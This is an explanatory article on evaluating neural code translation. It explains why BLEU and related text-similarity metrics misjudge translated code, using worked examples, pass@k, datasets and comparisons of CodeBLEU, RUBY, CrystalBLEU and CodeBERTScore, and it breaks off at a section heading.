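# Evaluating neural code translation: why BLEU falls short, how translation difficulty is graded, and which errors language models make

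## What is neural code translation, and what counts as a correct translation?

Neural code translation is the use of a trained neural network to rewrite a program in another programming language while keeping its behaviour. The input is called the source program, and the output is written in the target language. The best-known use is modernising old code. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java. Another use, mentioned in *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026), is porting a Python prototype to a compiled language for production.

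One of the examples in Lachaux and colleagues' paper is short enough to show whole. It is a function that averages two integers, first in C++ and then in Python:

```cpp
int compute_average(int a, int b){
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

```python
def compute_average(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2
```

Most of the differences are only spelling, but the division sign also behaves differently. Between two C++ integers, `/` drops the fractional part, so the average of 1 and 2 is 1. In Python, `/` gives 1.5, and `//` is needed to get 1. Lachaux and colleagues' model, TransCoder, wrote `/` in its default output and produced `//` only when they had it generate several candidates. The wrong version is valid Python, differs from the right one by a single character, and returns the right value whenever the sum is even.

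Even the version with `//` doesn't always match the C++ function. C++ integer division rounds towards zero and `//` rounds down, so for −1 and −2 the C++ function returns −1 and the Python one returns −2. This might matter in a program that averages temperatures, which can be negative, but it makes no difference in one that averages exam marks.

### From rewrite rules to language models

The oldest code translators, called transpilers, involve no learning. *AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2023) describes how they parse the source program into an abstract syntax tree (a tree of its loops, calls and expressions), then apply hand-written rules to turn each piece into its counterpart in the target language. C2Rust and JavaToCSharp, which work without a language model, are still in use. Somebody has to write all the rules, including one for every library function, and the output often reads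 badly or needs repair by hand.

Statistical translation, which researchers borrowed from work on human languages, replaced the rules with patterns learned from paired programs. In 2013, Nguyen and colleagues trained such a system on two open-source projects that existed in both Java and C#. Paired code is scarce, and the method handles long contexts poorly. In *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, phrase-based statistical translation exactly reproduced the human-written C# for 12.5% of Java functions, compared with 59.0% for a newer neural model built on CodeBERT.

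CodeBERT and CodeT5 are pre-trained models, which means they learned from a large body of code before anyone adapted them to translation. CodeBERT learned by filling in hidden tokens and detecting replaced ones. It has only an encoder, the half of a network that processes input, so translation requires training a decoder to generate the output. CodeT5 has both halves, and its training emphasizes identifiers, the names of variables and functions. Researchers usually fine-tune both models on paired programs. Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023) compare several models of this generation in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation*.

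TransCoder does without pairs. Its training has three parts:

1. The model fills in masked tokens in C++, Java and Python code. Shared tokens such as `for`, `if` and digits pull equivalent code in the three languages towards the same internal representation.
2. It reconstructs functions from corrupted copies, which teaches the decoder to write valid code.
3. It translates a real function, say from Python into C++, and then learns to recover the original Python from that C++. The C++ may be poor, but the Python that the model has to produce is always genuine. This step is called back-translation.

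Lachaux and colleagues report that TransCoder correctly translated 74.8% of functions from C++ to Java, compared with 61.0% for a commercial rule-based tool. The 74.8% counts a function as solved if any of 25 candidates works. With one output per function, TransCoder scored 60.9%, about the same as the rule-based tool. When it produced ten candidates and kept the most probable one, it scored 65.1%. TransCoder was therefore competitive without hand-written rules, but the size of its lead depends a good deal on how many candidates it produces and how they are counted.

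The current generation of neural code translators consists of large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code. A user can put the source program in a prompt and ask for a translation, without first training the model for that pair of languages. The field has moved towards these models gradually. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that 38.6% of 57 studies from 2020 to 2025 fine-tuned an existing model, 29.8% relied on prompting and 28.1% trained a model from scratch.

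### Why nobody can simply check for equivalence

A translation should be semantically equivalent to the original, meaning that the two programs behave the same on every input that matters. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Given any program P, one can write a program A that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0, and a program B that just prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

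This does not rule out a proof for a particular pair, and one for the averaging function would be easy. But proofs are hard to produce in bulk. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, note that verification is already difficult within narrow domains, let alone for the arbitrary problems in a benchmark. Testing every input is also impractical. Two 32-bit integers have about 18 quintillion possible combinations, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion per second.

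Evaluators have to decide which inputs matter and what it means for two programs to behave the same. For example, Python's `bin` puts "0b" in front of a binary number and Java's `Integer.toBinaryString` does not. Python also rounds a half to the nearest even number, unlike the other languages in HumanEval-X, the benchmark released with the CodeGeeX model. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes adjusting the expected answers to each language's conventions instead of requiring identical output. Lachaux and colleagues allowed small differences in decimal results and dropped functions that mainly print or write to a file. These choices are sensible, but another team could choose differently and get a different score from the same translations.

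### Three substitutes: a reference, tests, a human reader

Evaluators cannot check equivalence directly, so they rely on substitutes. The easiest is to compare the output with a reference translation, a version in the target language that a person wrote. Exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference token for token, is very strict. In Lachaux and colleagues' C++-to-Java experiment, 3.1% of outputs matched the reference, while 60.9% returned the right results. Under exact match, nearly all the working translations would have been false failures (correct translations marked as wrong). An output that matches the reference can also be wrong, because the reference itself may contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues found some in the model solutions of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems.

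BLEU is less strict than exact match because it gives credit for every short run of tokens that the output shares with the reference. CodeBLEU also gives credit for matching syntax and data flow. Chen and colleagues reviewed 57 studies and found that 24 used BLEU and 18 used CodeBLEU, more than any other measure.

The second substitute is to run the translation. Computational accuracy (CA) is the share of translations that run and pass all the tests supplied. Lachaux and colleagues, who introduced CA, generated ten random inputs for each function, ran the reference and the translation on them, and compared the results. If a function returned nothing and instead modified its input data, they compared the modified data. A wrong translation can still match the reference on all ten inputs, which is a false pass.

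A model can produce many translations of the same program, and pass@k measures what that is worth. It is the probability that at least one of k translations passes all the tests. Generating exactly k and looking gives a noisy answer, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

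where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose 3 of 10 translations pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, and the Codex paper by Chen and colleagues shows that this shortcut is biased.

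With one translation per program, pass@1 is the same as computational accuracy. Larger values of k are more lenient, because they assume that someone has the tests and can use them to pick out a correct translation. A score is therefore nearly meaningless unless k is reported. In *CodeGeeX*, the fine-tuned model scored 75% from Java to Python at k = 1 and 95% at k = 100.

Human judgement is the third substitute. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, three authors independently examined each model's translations of 100 programs and settled disagreements by majority vote. They accepted renamed variables and different library calls with the same meaning, which exact match cannot do. People can also explain why a translation fails, but human judgement is slow. In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) used eight labellers to work out what had gone wrong in 1,725 faulty translations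 by GPT-4 and build a taxonomy of the errors. The work took 630 hours, or about 22 minutes per translation.

### How a translation fails

Running the code also sorts the failures. Pan and colleagues use definitions that most later work shares:

- A compilation error means that the translation does not compile. Go, for example, refuses programs with unused variables or imports.
- A runtime error means that it compiles but crashes when run.
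- A functional error means that it runs to the end and gives a wrong result, like the averaging function with `/`.

They add non-terminating execution as a separate class, for programs that loop forever or wait for input that never comes. For example, when TransCoder translated a palindrome checker from C++ to Python, it left out the updates to the two position counters, so the loop never ends for any string longer than one character whose first and last characters match.

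A failed translation is classified by the first check it fails, so a program that does not compile may also contain an undetected functional error. Many translations compile and run but fail the tests. In Ahmad and colleagues' Java-to-Python experiment, 96.4% of the best model's translations ran without a compilation or runtime error, but only 6.8% passed the tests.

The distinction between compilation and runtime errors is less clear than the definitions suggest, because Python usually has no separate compilation step. Lachaux and colleagues count Python syntax errors as runtime errors and so report no compilation errors for translations into Python. By contrast, Pan and colleagues classify more than half of the failed translations into Python as compilation errors.

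### The datasets

A few datasets supply most of the programs in this field. The largest by far is CodeNet, which Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) collected from two websites that post programming problems and grade the answers automatically.

| Dataset | What it holds | Tests | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (translation part) | 11,800 pairs of Java and C# functions from open-source projects | None | review by Chen and colleagues |
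| XLCoST | Solutions from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks in seven languages, paired as snippets and as whole programs | None | Jiao and colleagues |
| TransCoder-test | 948 GeeksforGeeks functions in C++, Java and Python | For about half | Jiao and colleagues |
| CodeNet | 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems in 55 languages | Sample input and output for 51% of problems | Puri and colleagues |
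| AVATAR | Java and Python solutions to 9,515 problems | For 250 of the 1,906 evaluation problems | Ahmad and colleagues |
| EvalPlus (HumanEval+) | 164 Python problems | For all, 764 each on average | Liu and colleagues |
| HumanEval-X | The 164 HumanEval problems in C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Python | For all | *CodeGeeX* |

Some programs in XLCoST do not compile, according to *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Only 53.6% of CodeNet submissions are correct solutions, so researchers have to filter out the incorrect ones before using them as source programs.

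EvalPlus was designed to test how well models write code from descriptions. Pan and colleagues adapted it to test Python-to-Java translation by translating tests into Java by hand. Their version has 2,682 tests for the 164 programs, or about 16 per program, far fewer than the average of 764 in EvalPlus.

HumanEval-X gives the model the source program and the first line of the target function, which includes its name and types. When Pan and colleagues tried CodeGeeX on the same dataset with a prompt that left out the translation's imports, class declaration and method signature, its pass@1 fell from 25.6% to 0.02%. A newer extension, HumanEval-X++, covers 25 target languages. Because writing tests by hand for that many languages would be slow, *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) uses a rule-based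 transpiler to convert the Python tests.

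## How is BLEU computed on code, and why does it miss errors of meaning?

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation between human languages, where its scores agreed well with human judgments and cost far less to obtain. Researchers then applied it to code with few changes. It requires only a reference translation and a tokeniser (a program that splits code into tokens), and no compiler or tests.

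### The formula

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. BLEU-4, the usual version, uses n-grams of one to four tokens. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Under a rule called clipping, an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. For example, if the reference has three semicolons and the output consists of five semicolons, p₁ is 3/5.

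The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)) = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing only the few tokens it predicted with high confidence. An output half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by exp(−1), or about 0.37. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and most papers multiply it by 100.

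### A worked example

Suppose the reference is this loop, which adds up the n elements of an array `a`. It has 21 tokens, separated here by spaces:

```
for ( int i = 0 ; i < n ; i ++ ) s += a [ i ] ;
```

Here are three possible outputs and their scores:

| Change to the loop | Effect on the program | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` | Reads past the end of the array | 20/21 | 18/20 | 16/19 | 14/18 | 1 | 86.6 |
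| A bare `;` replaces the body `s += a [ i ] ;` | Adds up nothing | 15/15 | 13/14 | 12/13 | 11/12 | 0.67 | 63.1 |
| `i` becomes `k` throughout | None | 17/21 | 12/20 | 7/19 | 3/18 | 1 | 41.6 |

The only correct program has the lowest score. The `<=` bug changes one token, which appears in one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, so 10 of the output's 78 n-grams no longer match the reference. Renaming `i` changes four tokens spread along the line, so 39 n-grams no longer match.

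BLEU misses errors of meaning partly because it weights every token equally. A comparison sign that decides whether the program crashes counts as much as the name of a counter. The Python averaging function with `/` in place of `//` scores 87.6 against the correct version. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe a function that computes the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable, and it scores 95.47. The longer the program, the less a single bug lowers the score. One wrong token in the middle of a 200-token function leaves BLEU at about 98.7.

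BLEU also takes no account of order beyond four tokens. Take the version with `<=` and swap everything before that sign with everything after it:

```
n ; i ++ ) s += a [ i ] ; <= for ( int i = 0 ; i
```

No compiler would accept this, but every n-gram that matched before still matches, so BLEU is still 86.6.

The renamed loop scores low for a different reason. BLEU compares it with a single reference, even though many other programs would also be correct. The formula allows several references, but code datasets usually supply only one, and no list could include every correct program. When Ren and colleagues scored C# translations written by human experts against the reference, the experts got 81.14, and the best model in the same comparison got 80.18. Even a competent programmer therefore can't realistically be expected to score 100.

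### Tokenisation and other settings

The scores above depend on treating every symbol as a separate token. Suppose an evaluator splits the code only at spaces. In ordinary formatting the reference loop is

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
```

which has 12 pieces, such as `(int` and `a[i];`. The `<=` bug now scores 73.5 instead of 86.6. The renamed loop has no run of three pieces in common with the reference, so p₃ is zero and BLEU is zero too. Even the identical program scores zero if its author leaves out the optional spaces and writes `for(int i=0;i<n;i++) s+=a[i];`.

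Jiao and colleagues noticed during their experiments that the BLEU calculation counted `Array.sort()` as one token, although it contains five. They fixed this by inserting spaces between all tokens before scoring.

BLEU can also give a score of zero to an output that is nearly identical to the reference. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, point out that if a reference has seven tokens and the output gets only the fourth one wrong, no 4-gram matches and the score is zero. Some implementations avoid this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. The original BLEU avoids most zeros by adding up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, which gives one score for the set. Averaging a separate score for each program generally gives a different number.

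Papers differ in all these choices. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of models that write comments for code, warns that two BLEU scores are comparable only if they use the same calculation, tokenisation and data filtering. A difference of a few points between two papers may come entirely from these choices rather than from the models.

### Comparing BLEU with a programmer's judgement

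The worked example proves that BLEU can rank translations wrongly, but not that it often does. The most direct study of that question is by Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* They collected 34,209 pairs of methods (functions that belong to a class) from nine open-source projects that developers had ported from Java to C#. Three systems translated the Java methods:

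- lpSMT, a statistical system that treats code as a plain sequence of tokens
- mppSMT, a statistical system that translates each syntactic unit separately and keeps track of data types
- GNMT, Google's neural system for human languages

For each system, Tran and colleagues drew a random sample of 375 translations. A developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared each one with the Java original and the human-written C#, then gave it a score:

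- 4: does the same as the reference and is usable as it stands
- 3: needs small changes, which the developer would be willing to make
- 2: the developer cannot decide whether to reuse it
- 1: has some usable parts but is not worth fixing
- 0: useless, and easier to rewrite from nothing

The table gives each system's mean score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Spearman correlation between the scores and BLEU. A correlation of 1 would mean that BLEU and the developer ranked the translations identically, and 0 would mean no relation between the rankings.

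| System | Mean score from the developer | Correlation with BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 0.714 | 0.658 |
| lpSMT | 0.879 | 0.570 |
| mppSMT | 0.914 | 0.523 |

Tran and colleagues call these correlations weak. "Moderate" might be fairer, but they are too low for judging a single translation. Among lpSMT's translations with a BLEU of about 0.75, the developer's scores ranged from 0.25 to 1. One lpSMT output had a BLEU of 0.673 but put an opening brace in the middle of a constructor call and did not compile. When mppSMT replaced a `foreach` loop with an ordinary counting loop, the developer gave the translation full marks, but its BLEU was 0.4, partly because the calculation counted `IsSimilar(` as one token and `IsSimilar (` as two.

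The correlation is lowest for mppSMT, the best system. This may be because most of its translations were right, so the differences in BLEU among them were largely differences in wording. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but if the correlation does fall as systems improve, BLEU would be less useful for evaluating current models, which get most short functions right.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether two systems with equal BLEU are equally good. They reordered the matching phrases in mppSMT's outputs, as in the scrambled loop above, which leaves the BLEU score unchanged. The developer gave the shuffled system a mean score of 0.62, against 0.88 for the original. (The paper gives 0.88 for mppSMT here and 0.914 in its comparison of the three systems.) The gap is about one point on the 0-to-4 scale, much too large to be chance. One shuffled method begins `public bool } String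 name )`. Even 0.62 is perhaps surprisingly high. An output identical to the reference has no mismatch at which to cut it, so presumably many methods were left intact.

All the scores in this study come from one developer, so we can't know how far a second would have agreed. They made 2,250 judgements in about 45 hours, or about 72 seconds each, which is enough time to notice a missing statement but perhaps not a wrong loop boundary. The scale also mixes correctness with willingness to fix the code. This probably makes BLEU look better than it is, because a translation with one wrong sign can earn 3 out of 4, whereas a good test would fail it.

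lpSMT and mppSMT are also old systems, from 2013 and 2015. The shuffling experiment proves that BLEU can fail to detect when code is in the wrong order, but today's language models seldom make that error. Correct code that differs from the reference has become a bigger problem, because these models have their own coding patterns.

### When the model with the lower BLEU is better

Jiao and colleagues' results contain the clearest case. They tested models on G-TransEval, a benchmark of 400 programs that they sorted into four types of increasing difficulty, all with unit tests. These are some of the results from Java to Python:

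| Programs | Model | BLEU | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, the easiest (125 programs) | TransCoder | 86.28 | 57.6 |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.27 | 96.0 |
| Type 4, the hardest (25 programs) | TransCoder-ST | 50.99 | 4.0 |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 27.59 | 72.0 |

In both of these comparisons, BLEU favors the model that produces fewer working translations. On the easiest programs, TransCoder scores 31 BLEU points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo but produces 72 working translations, compared with gpt-3.5-turbo's 120. On the hardest programs, TransCoder-ST, a later version trained with the help of automatically generated tests, scores nearly twice as high as gpt-3.5-turbo on BLEU but produces one working translation, compared with gpt-3.5-turbo's 18.

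Jiao and colleagues suggest that BLEU favours similar tokens over correct behaviour, but they do not explain why the gap is so large from Java to Python. On each of the three easier types, the two large language models they tested get BLEU scores between 54 and 63 from Java to Python, and between 74 and 93 from Python to Java. The lower scores seem more likely to come from something systematic about the Python output, such as its style or the way the evaluation split it into tokens. Difficulty can't explain them, because gpt-3.5-turbo passes more tests when translating into Python than into Java.

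The problem is not confined to large language models. On the type 1 programs from Java to C++, Jiao and colleagues' four smaller models come out nearly in reverse order:

| Model | BLEU | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 94.14 | 90.4 |
| CodeBERT | 93.83 | 83.2 |
| TransCoder | 89.73 | 94.4 |
| TransCoder-ST | 87.95 | 97.6 |

At the top of the scale, BLEU can separate translations only by small differences like these. Java and C++ share so many tokens that even the untranslated source can score about 90 on easy programs.

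Training data can also give a model an advantage in BLEU. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 on XLCoST, which draws on GeeksforGeeks just as TransCoder-test does. The two models therefore learned the site's naming habits, which probably raised their BLEU on TransCoder-test. For G-TransEval, Jiao and colleagues rewrote the references to follow Google's style guide. This may have reduced the advantage but did not remove it everywhere. In Java to C++ translation, CodeT5 still has a higher BLEU than both versions of TransCoder on the three easier types.

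Evtikhiev and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a related task, writing short pieces of Python from English descriptions. Codex, an early large language model for code, scored 33.04 BLEU and an older model trained on the dataset scored 33.14, but programmers rated Codex's outputs 59.85 out of 100 and the older model's 40.10. Codex had seen only three examples from the dataset, so it had little chance to learn the style of the dataset's code.

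Newer translation systems show the same pattern, at least on CodeBLEU, which includes BLEU as one of its four parts. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*. VIM-PT, a small model from 2024, had a CodeBLEU close to that of UniTrans, where a large language model repairs its translations after running tests. On G-TransEval, 34.30% of VIM-PT's translations passed the tests, compared with 94.36% for UniTrans.

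### The case for BLEU

BLEU has sensible defenders. Ren and colleagues argue that running translations is less practical because each language needs a suitable compiler and computing resources. Evtikhiev and colleagues add that somebody has to write the tests, and that weak models may pass too few of them for the results to distinguish one model from another. They also note that pass-or-fail testing gives no credit to code that is nearly right and easy to repair.

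The points about cost are fair. Partial credit is a good argument for some graded score, but BLEU is a poor measure of how much repair a translation needs. Fixing the `<=` takes one keystroke and fixing the scrambled loop means rewriting it, yet both translations score 86.6.

BLEU's defenders can also point to a much higher correlation than the ones Tran and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues asked ten judges to rate translations from Java to C# on a scale from 1 to 5, and BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.940. However, that figure rests on just four pairs of averages:

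| Source of the translations | BLEU | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based statistical system | 44.53 | 3.25 |
| Transformer (a neural network) | 54.84 | 3.77 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT | 80.18 | 4.04 |
| Human experts | 81.14 | 4.25 |

With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ren and colleagues also tested BLEU on an easier task. They compared whole systems, while Tran and colleagues compared individual translations, and lucky and unlucky choices of wording partly cancel out over many programs. BLEU could therefore be poor at judging one translation but still reasonable at ranking systems.

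Averaging works only if the systems write code in a similar way. Ren and colleagues took their data from four open-source projects, so the three automatic systems probably picked up much the same conventions. If one model consistently writes differently from the reference, as gpt-3.5-turbo probably did, all its translations lose points for the same reason, and averaging doesn't help.

A large BLEU lead is more reliable than a small one, though how large it has to be depends on the data. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 81 models on their Python task. Five were real, and they made the rest by replacing up to 30% of a real model's outputs with better or worse ones. When two models' BLEU scores differed significantly, the BLEU result conflicted with the programmers' verdict on 15.1% of pairs with a gap of 2 to 5 points, 12.0% with a gap of 5 to 10 points, and 0.6% with a larger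 gap. A ten-point lead is not always enough, since TransCoder's misleading lead over gpt-3.5-turbo was three times that size. Many of the artificial models in the Python comparison share most of their outputs, which makes them far more alike than two independently built models.

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, dispensed with human raters and checked BLEU against execution. They generated 1,024 random C programs that compute a checksum as they run, and compiled them to machine-level code. A language model from Meta then translated this code back into a higher-level form. The translation was correct if it produced the same checksum after recompiling. Näumann and colleagues computed BLEU between the original assembly code and the recompiled version. They did this for programs compiled without optimisation and for programs compiled with heavy optimisation:

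| Compiler setting | Mean BLEU-4, correct translations | Mean BLEU-4, wrong translations | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Heavy optimisation | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

For the unoptimised programs, BLEU did not help distinguish correct translations from wrong ones. This result may not carry over fully to translation between languages such as Java and Python. Recompiling can change the text of a correct program, and the test covers only one model and excludes translations that did not compile, which might have been the easiest to detect with BLEU. But using a single model means that differences in style between models can't explain the failure.

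BLEU is easier to defend as a rough guide during development, because successive versions of one model tend to produce similar code and running tests on every version would take longer. Jiao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the data and kept the version with the highest BLEU on a separate set of programs. A small gain in BLEU can still come with a loss in correctness, so it makes sense to run tests on the last few candidates.

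Recent papers rely less on BLEU than earlier ones did. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in code generation research. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) still reports both for a first look at similarity, but uses compilation and tests to judge correctness. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) makes tests its main criterion and keeps only CodeBLEU as a supplement.

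## Do metrics designed for code do better than BLEU?

CodeBLEU, which several recent papers still report alongside test results, is the best-known attempt to repair BLEU for code. Ren and colleagues kept BLEU as one part of the score and added three others:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

- BLEU_weight is the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the reference. Keywords such as `for` and `return` count five times as much as other tokens, and the brevity penalty applies again.
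- Match_ast is the share of the subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the output's tree. Ren and colleagues leave out the leaves, which hold the names, so renaming a variable costs nothing here.
- Match_df compares data flow, a record of where each variable gets its value. It is the share of the reference's links between variables that also occur in the output, after renaming all variables in order of appearance.

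Ren and colleagues first gave each part a weight of 0.25. They later recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so that structure makes up 80% of the score.

The tree match penalises missing and misplaced code. The scrambled loop that scored 86.6 on BLEU would have a much lower tree match, because its pieces no longer form a loop. The data-flow match can detect a wrong variable that the tree match misses. In the array-mean function that returns the wrong variable, the tree match is 100 because `return x` and `return y` have the same shape, but the data-flow match detects that the returned value comes from a different place.

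### A wrong operator

Neither addition helps with a wrong operator. If `<` becomes `<=` in the summing loop, the tree still has a comparison of `i` with `n` in the same position, and only the operator, which is a leaf, differs. The data flow is also unchanged, because `i` still starts at 0 and counts up, and `s` still gets its value from the array.

| Change to the loop | BLEU | BLEU_weight | Match_ast | Match_df | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
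|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` (wrong) | 86.6 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 | 98.3 |
| `i` becomes `k` throughout (correct) | 41.6 | 86.2 | 100 | 100 | 81.9 | 92.8 |

CodeBLEU penalizes the renamed loop much less than BLEU does, but it still scores the wrong program above the correct one. The bug also lowers the score less than it did under BLEU, and least with the recommended weights. The same would happen if the averaging function used `/` in place of `//`.

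### The evidence for CodeBLEU

On translation from Java to C#, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.970 between CodeBLEU and their judges' ratings, against 0.940 for BLEU. Exact match reached 0.968, and the tree match alone reached 0.977. All these correlations were calculated from just four averages, one for each system. BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU each put the four systems in the same order as the judges did, so the experiment could not have shown that CodeBLEU ranks systems better. Ren and colleagues also chose the recommended weights by trying seven combinations on the same data they used to measure the correlations.

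Jiao and colleagues provide a harder test, because their models write code in different styles and they ran the translations. These are the results from Java to Python on the easiest programs (type 1), including StarCoderBase, an open large language model for code:

| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder-ST | 90.12 | 88.66 | 80.8 |
| TransCoder | 86.28 | 83.73 | 57.6 |
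| CodeT5 | 82.71 | 83.07 | 88.0 |
| CodeBERT | 81.37 | 82.67 | 78.4 |
| StarCoderBase | 61.11 | 73.84 | 85.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.27 | 69.39 | 96.0 |

CodeBLEU ranks the six models in the same order as BLEU, so someone choosing a model by CodeBLEU would still choose the wrong one. The model that passes the tests most often ranks last, and the one that passes least often ranks second. CodeBLEU does narrow TransCoder's lead over gpt-3.5-turbo, from 31 points under BLEU to 14 under CodeBLEU.

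### RUBY: graphs where possible

Tran and colleagues proposed a replacement for BLEU, called RUBY, in the paper that tested BLEU against a developer's scores. RUBY uses program dependence graphs, which link each part of a program to the parts whose values or conditions it depends on. A `foreach` loop and a counting loop that do the same job can have equivalent graphs even though their text differs.

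RUBY compares the two graphs if it can build both. If it can't, it compares syntax trees, and if the output doesn't parse either, it compares the text token by token. Each comparison counts the edits that would turn one version into the other. For graphs, the score is

1 − (number of edits) / (size of reference graph + size of output graph)

where size is the number of nodes plus the number of links. The table gives the correlation of each score with the developer's judgement, and the number of outputs, out of 375 per system, for which a graph or a tree was available.

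| System | BLEU | RUBY | Graphs alone | Trees alone | Text alone | Outputs with a graph | Outputs with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.764 | 0.927 | 0.734 | 0.692 | 128 | 155 |
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.815 | 0.910 | 0.820 | 0.549 | 239 | 292 |
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.747 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.533 | 75 | 123 |

RUBY does better than BLEU on all three systems. It also passes the shuffling test that BLEU failed. Reordering mppSMT's phrases lowered the average RUBY score by 0.258, almost the same as the 0.268 drop in the developer's score.

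The last two columns show a problem with these results. Only 75 of lpSMT's 375 outputs were good enough to yield a graph. About two-thirds had no usable tree either, so RUBY compared their text instead. On lpSMT, this text comparison correlates with the developer's scores slightly less well than BLEU does. The high correlations for graphs alone come only from outputs that were good enough to analyse, so they aren't comparable with BLEU's figures for all 375. Current models write code that parses far more often, so the fallback to text would probably matter less for them.

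Small bugs barely lower the score even when a metric compares graphs. If each graph has 20 nodes and links in total and a wrong operator changes one node, the score is 1 − 1/40, or 0.975. TSED, a newer metric described in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), has the same problem. It uses only edits between syntax trees.

### CrystalBLEU and embedding scores

Unrelated programs in one language share many n-grams, such as `; i ++ )`, because of its syntax and conventions. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) therefore removes the most frequent n-grams in a large collection of code before computing BLEU. Eghbali and Pradel recommend removing 500, according to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write driving scenarios for simulators. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) removes only 50, so CrystalBLEU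 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Eghbali and Pradel report that CrystalBLEU separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU. They measure this by distinguishability, the average score of equivalent program pairs divided by the average score of non-equivalent pairs. This ratio can make a metric look better than it is. If equivalent pairs all score 0.6 and the others score 0.3, the ratio is 2. Squaring every score raises it to 4 without changing how the pairs rank.

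CrystalBLEU still compares text, so different wording lowers the score. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in Java. The reference returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate does the same with a differently written loop, and the other only returns whether the item is there. Both BLEU and CrystalBLEU give the second candidate the higher score.

CodeBERTScore gets this example right. It uses a version of CodeBERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and the code around it. It then finds the most similar reference token for each output token, and the most similar output token for each reference token. Two variables with different names can therefore match if they play the same role. The metric averages the similarities in each direction to get a precision and a recall, then combines them into one score.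 Before matching, Zhou and colleagues discard punctuation and other symbols except arithmetic operators. If we take this rule literally, it removes both `<` and `<=`, so the bug in the loop could affect the score only through small changes in the vectors of nearby tokens.

Zhou and colleagues compared the metrics with test results on programs that Codex wrote from descriptions in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. The rank correlations with passing the tests were low for every metric:

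| Metric | Lowest of the four languages | Highest of the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.06 | 0.31 |

METEOR, a 2005 metric for human languages, did better than CodeBERTScore on Java and JavaScript. CodeBLEU ranked below BLEU in all four languages by one correlation measure, but slightly above it in three by another, Kendall's.

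### How big a difference counts

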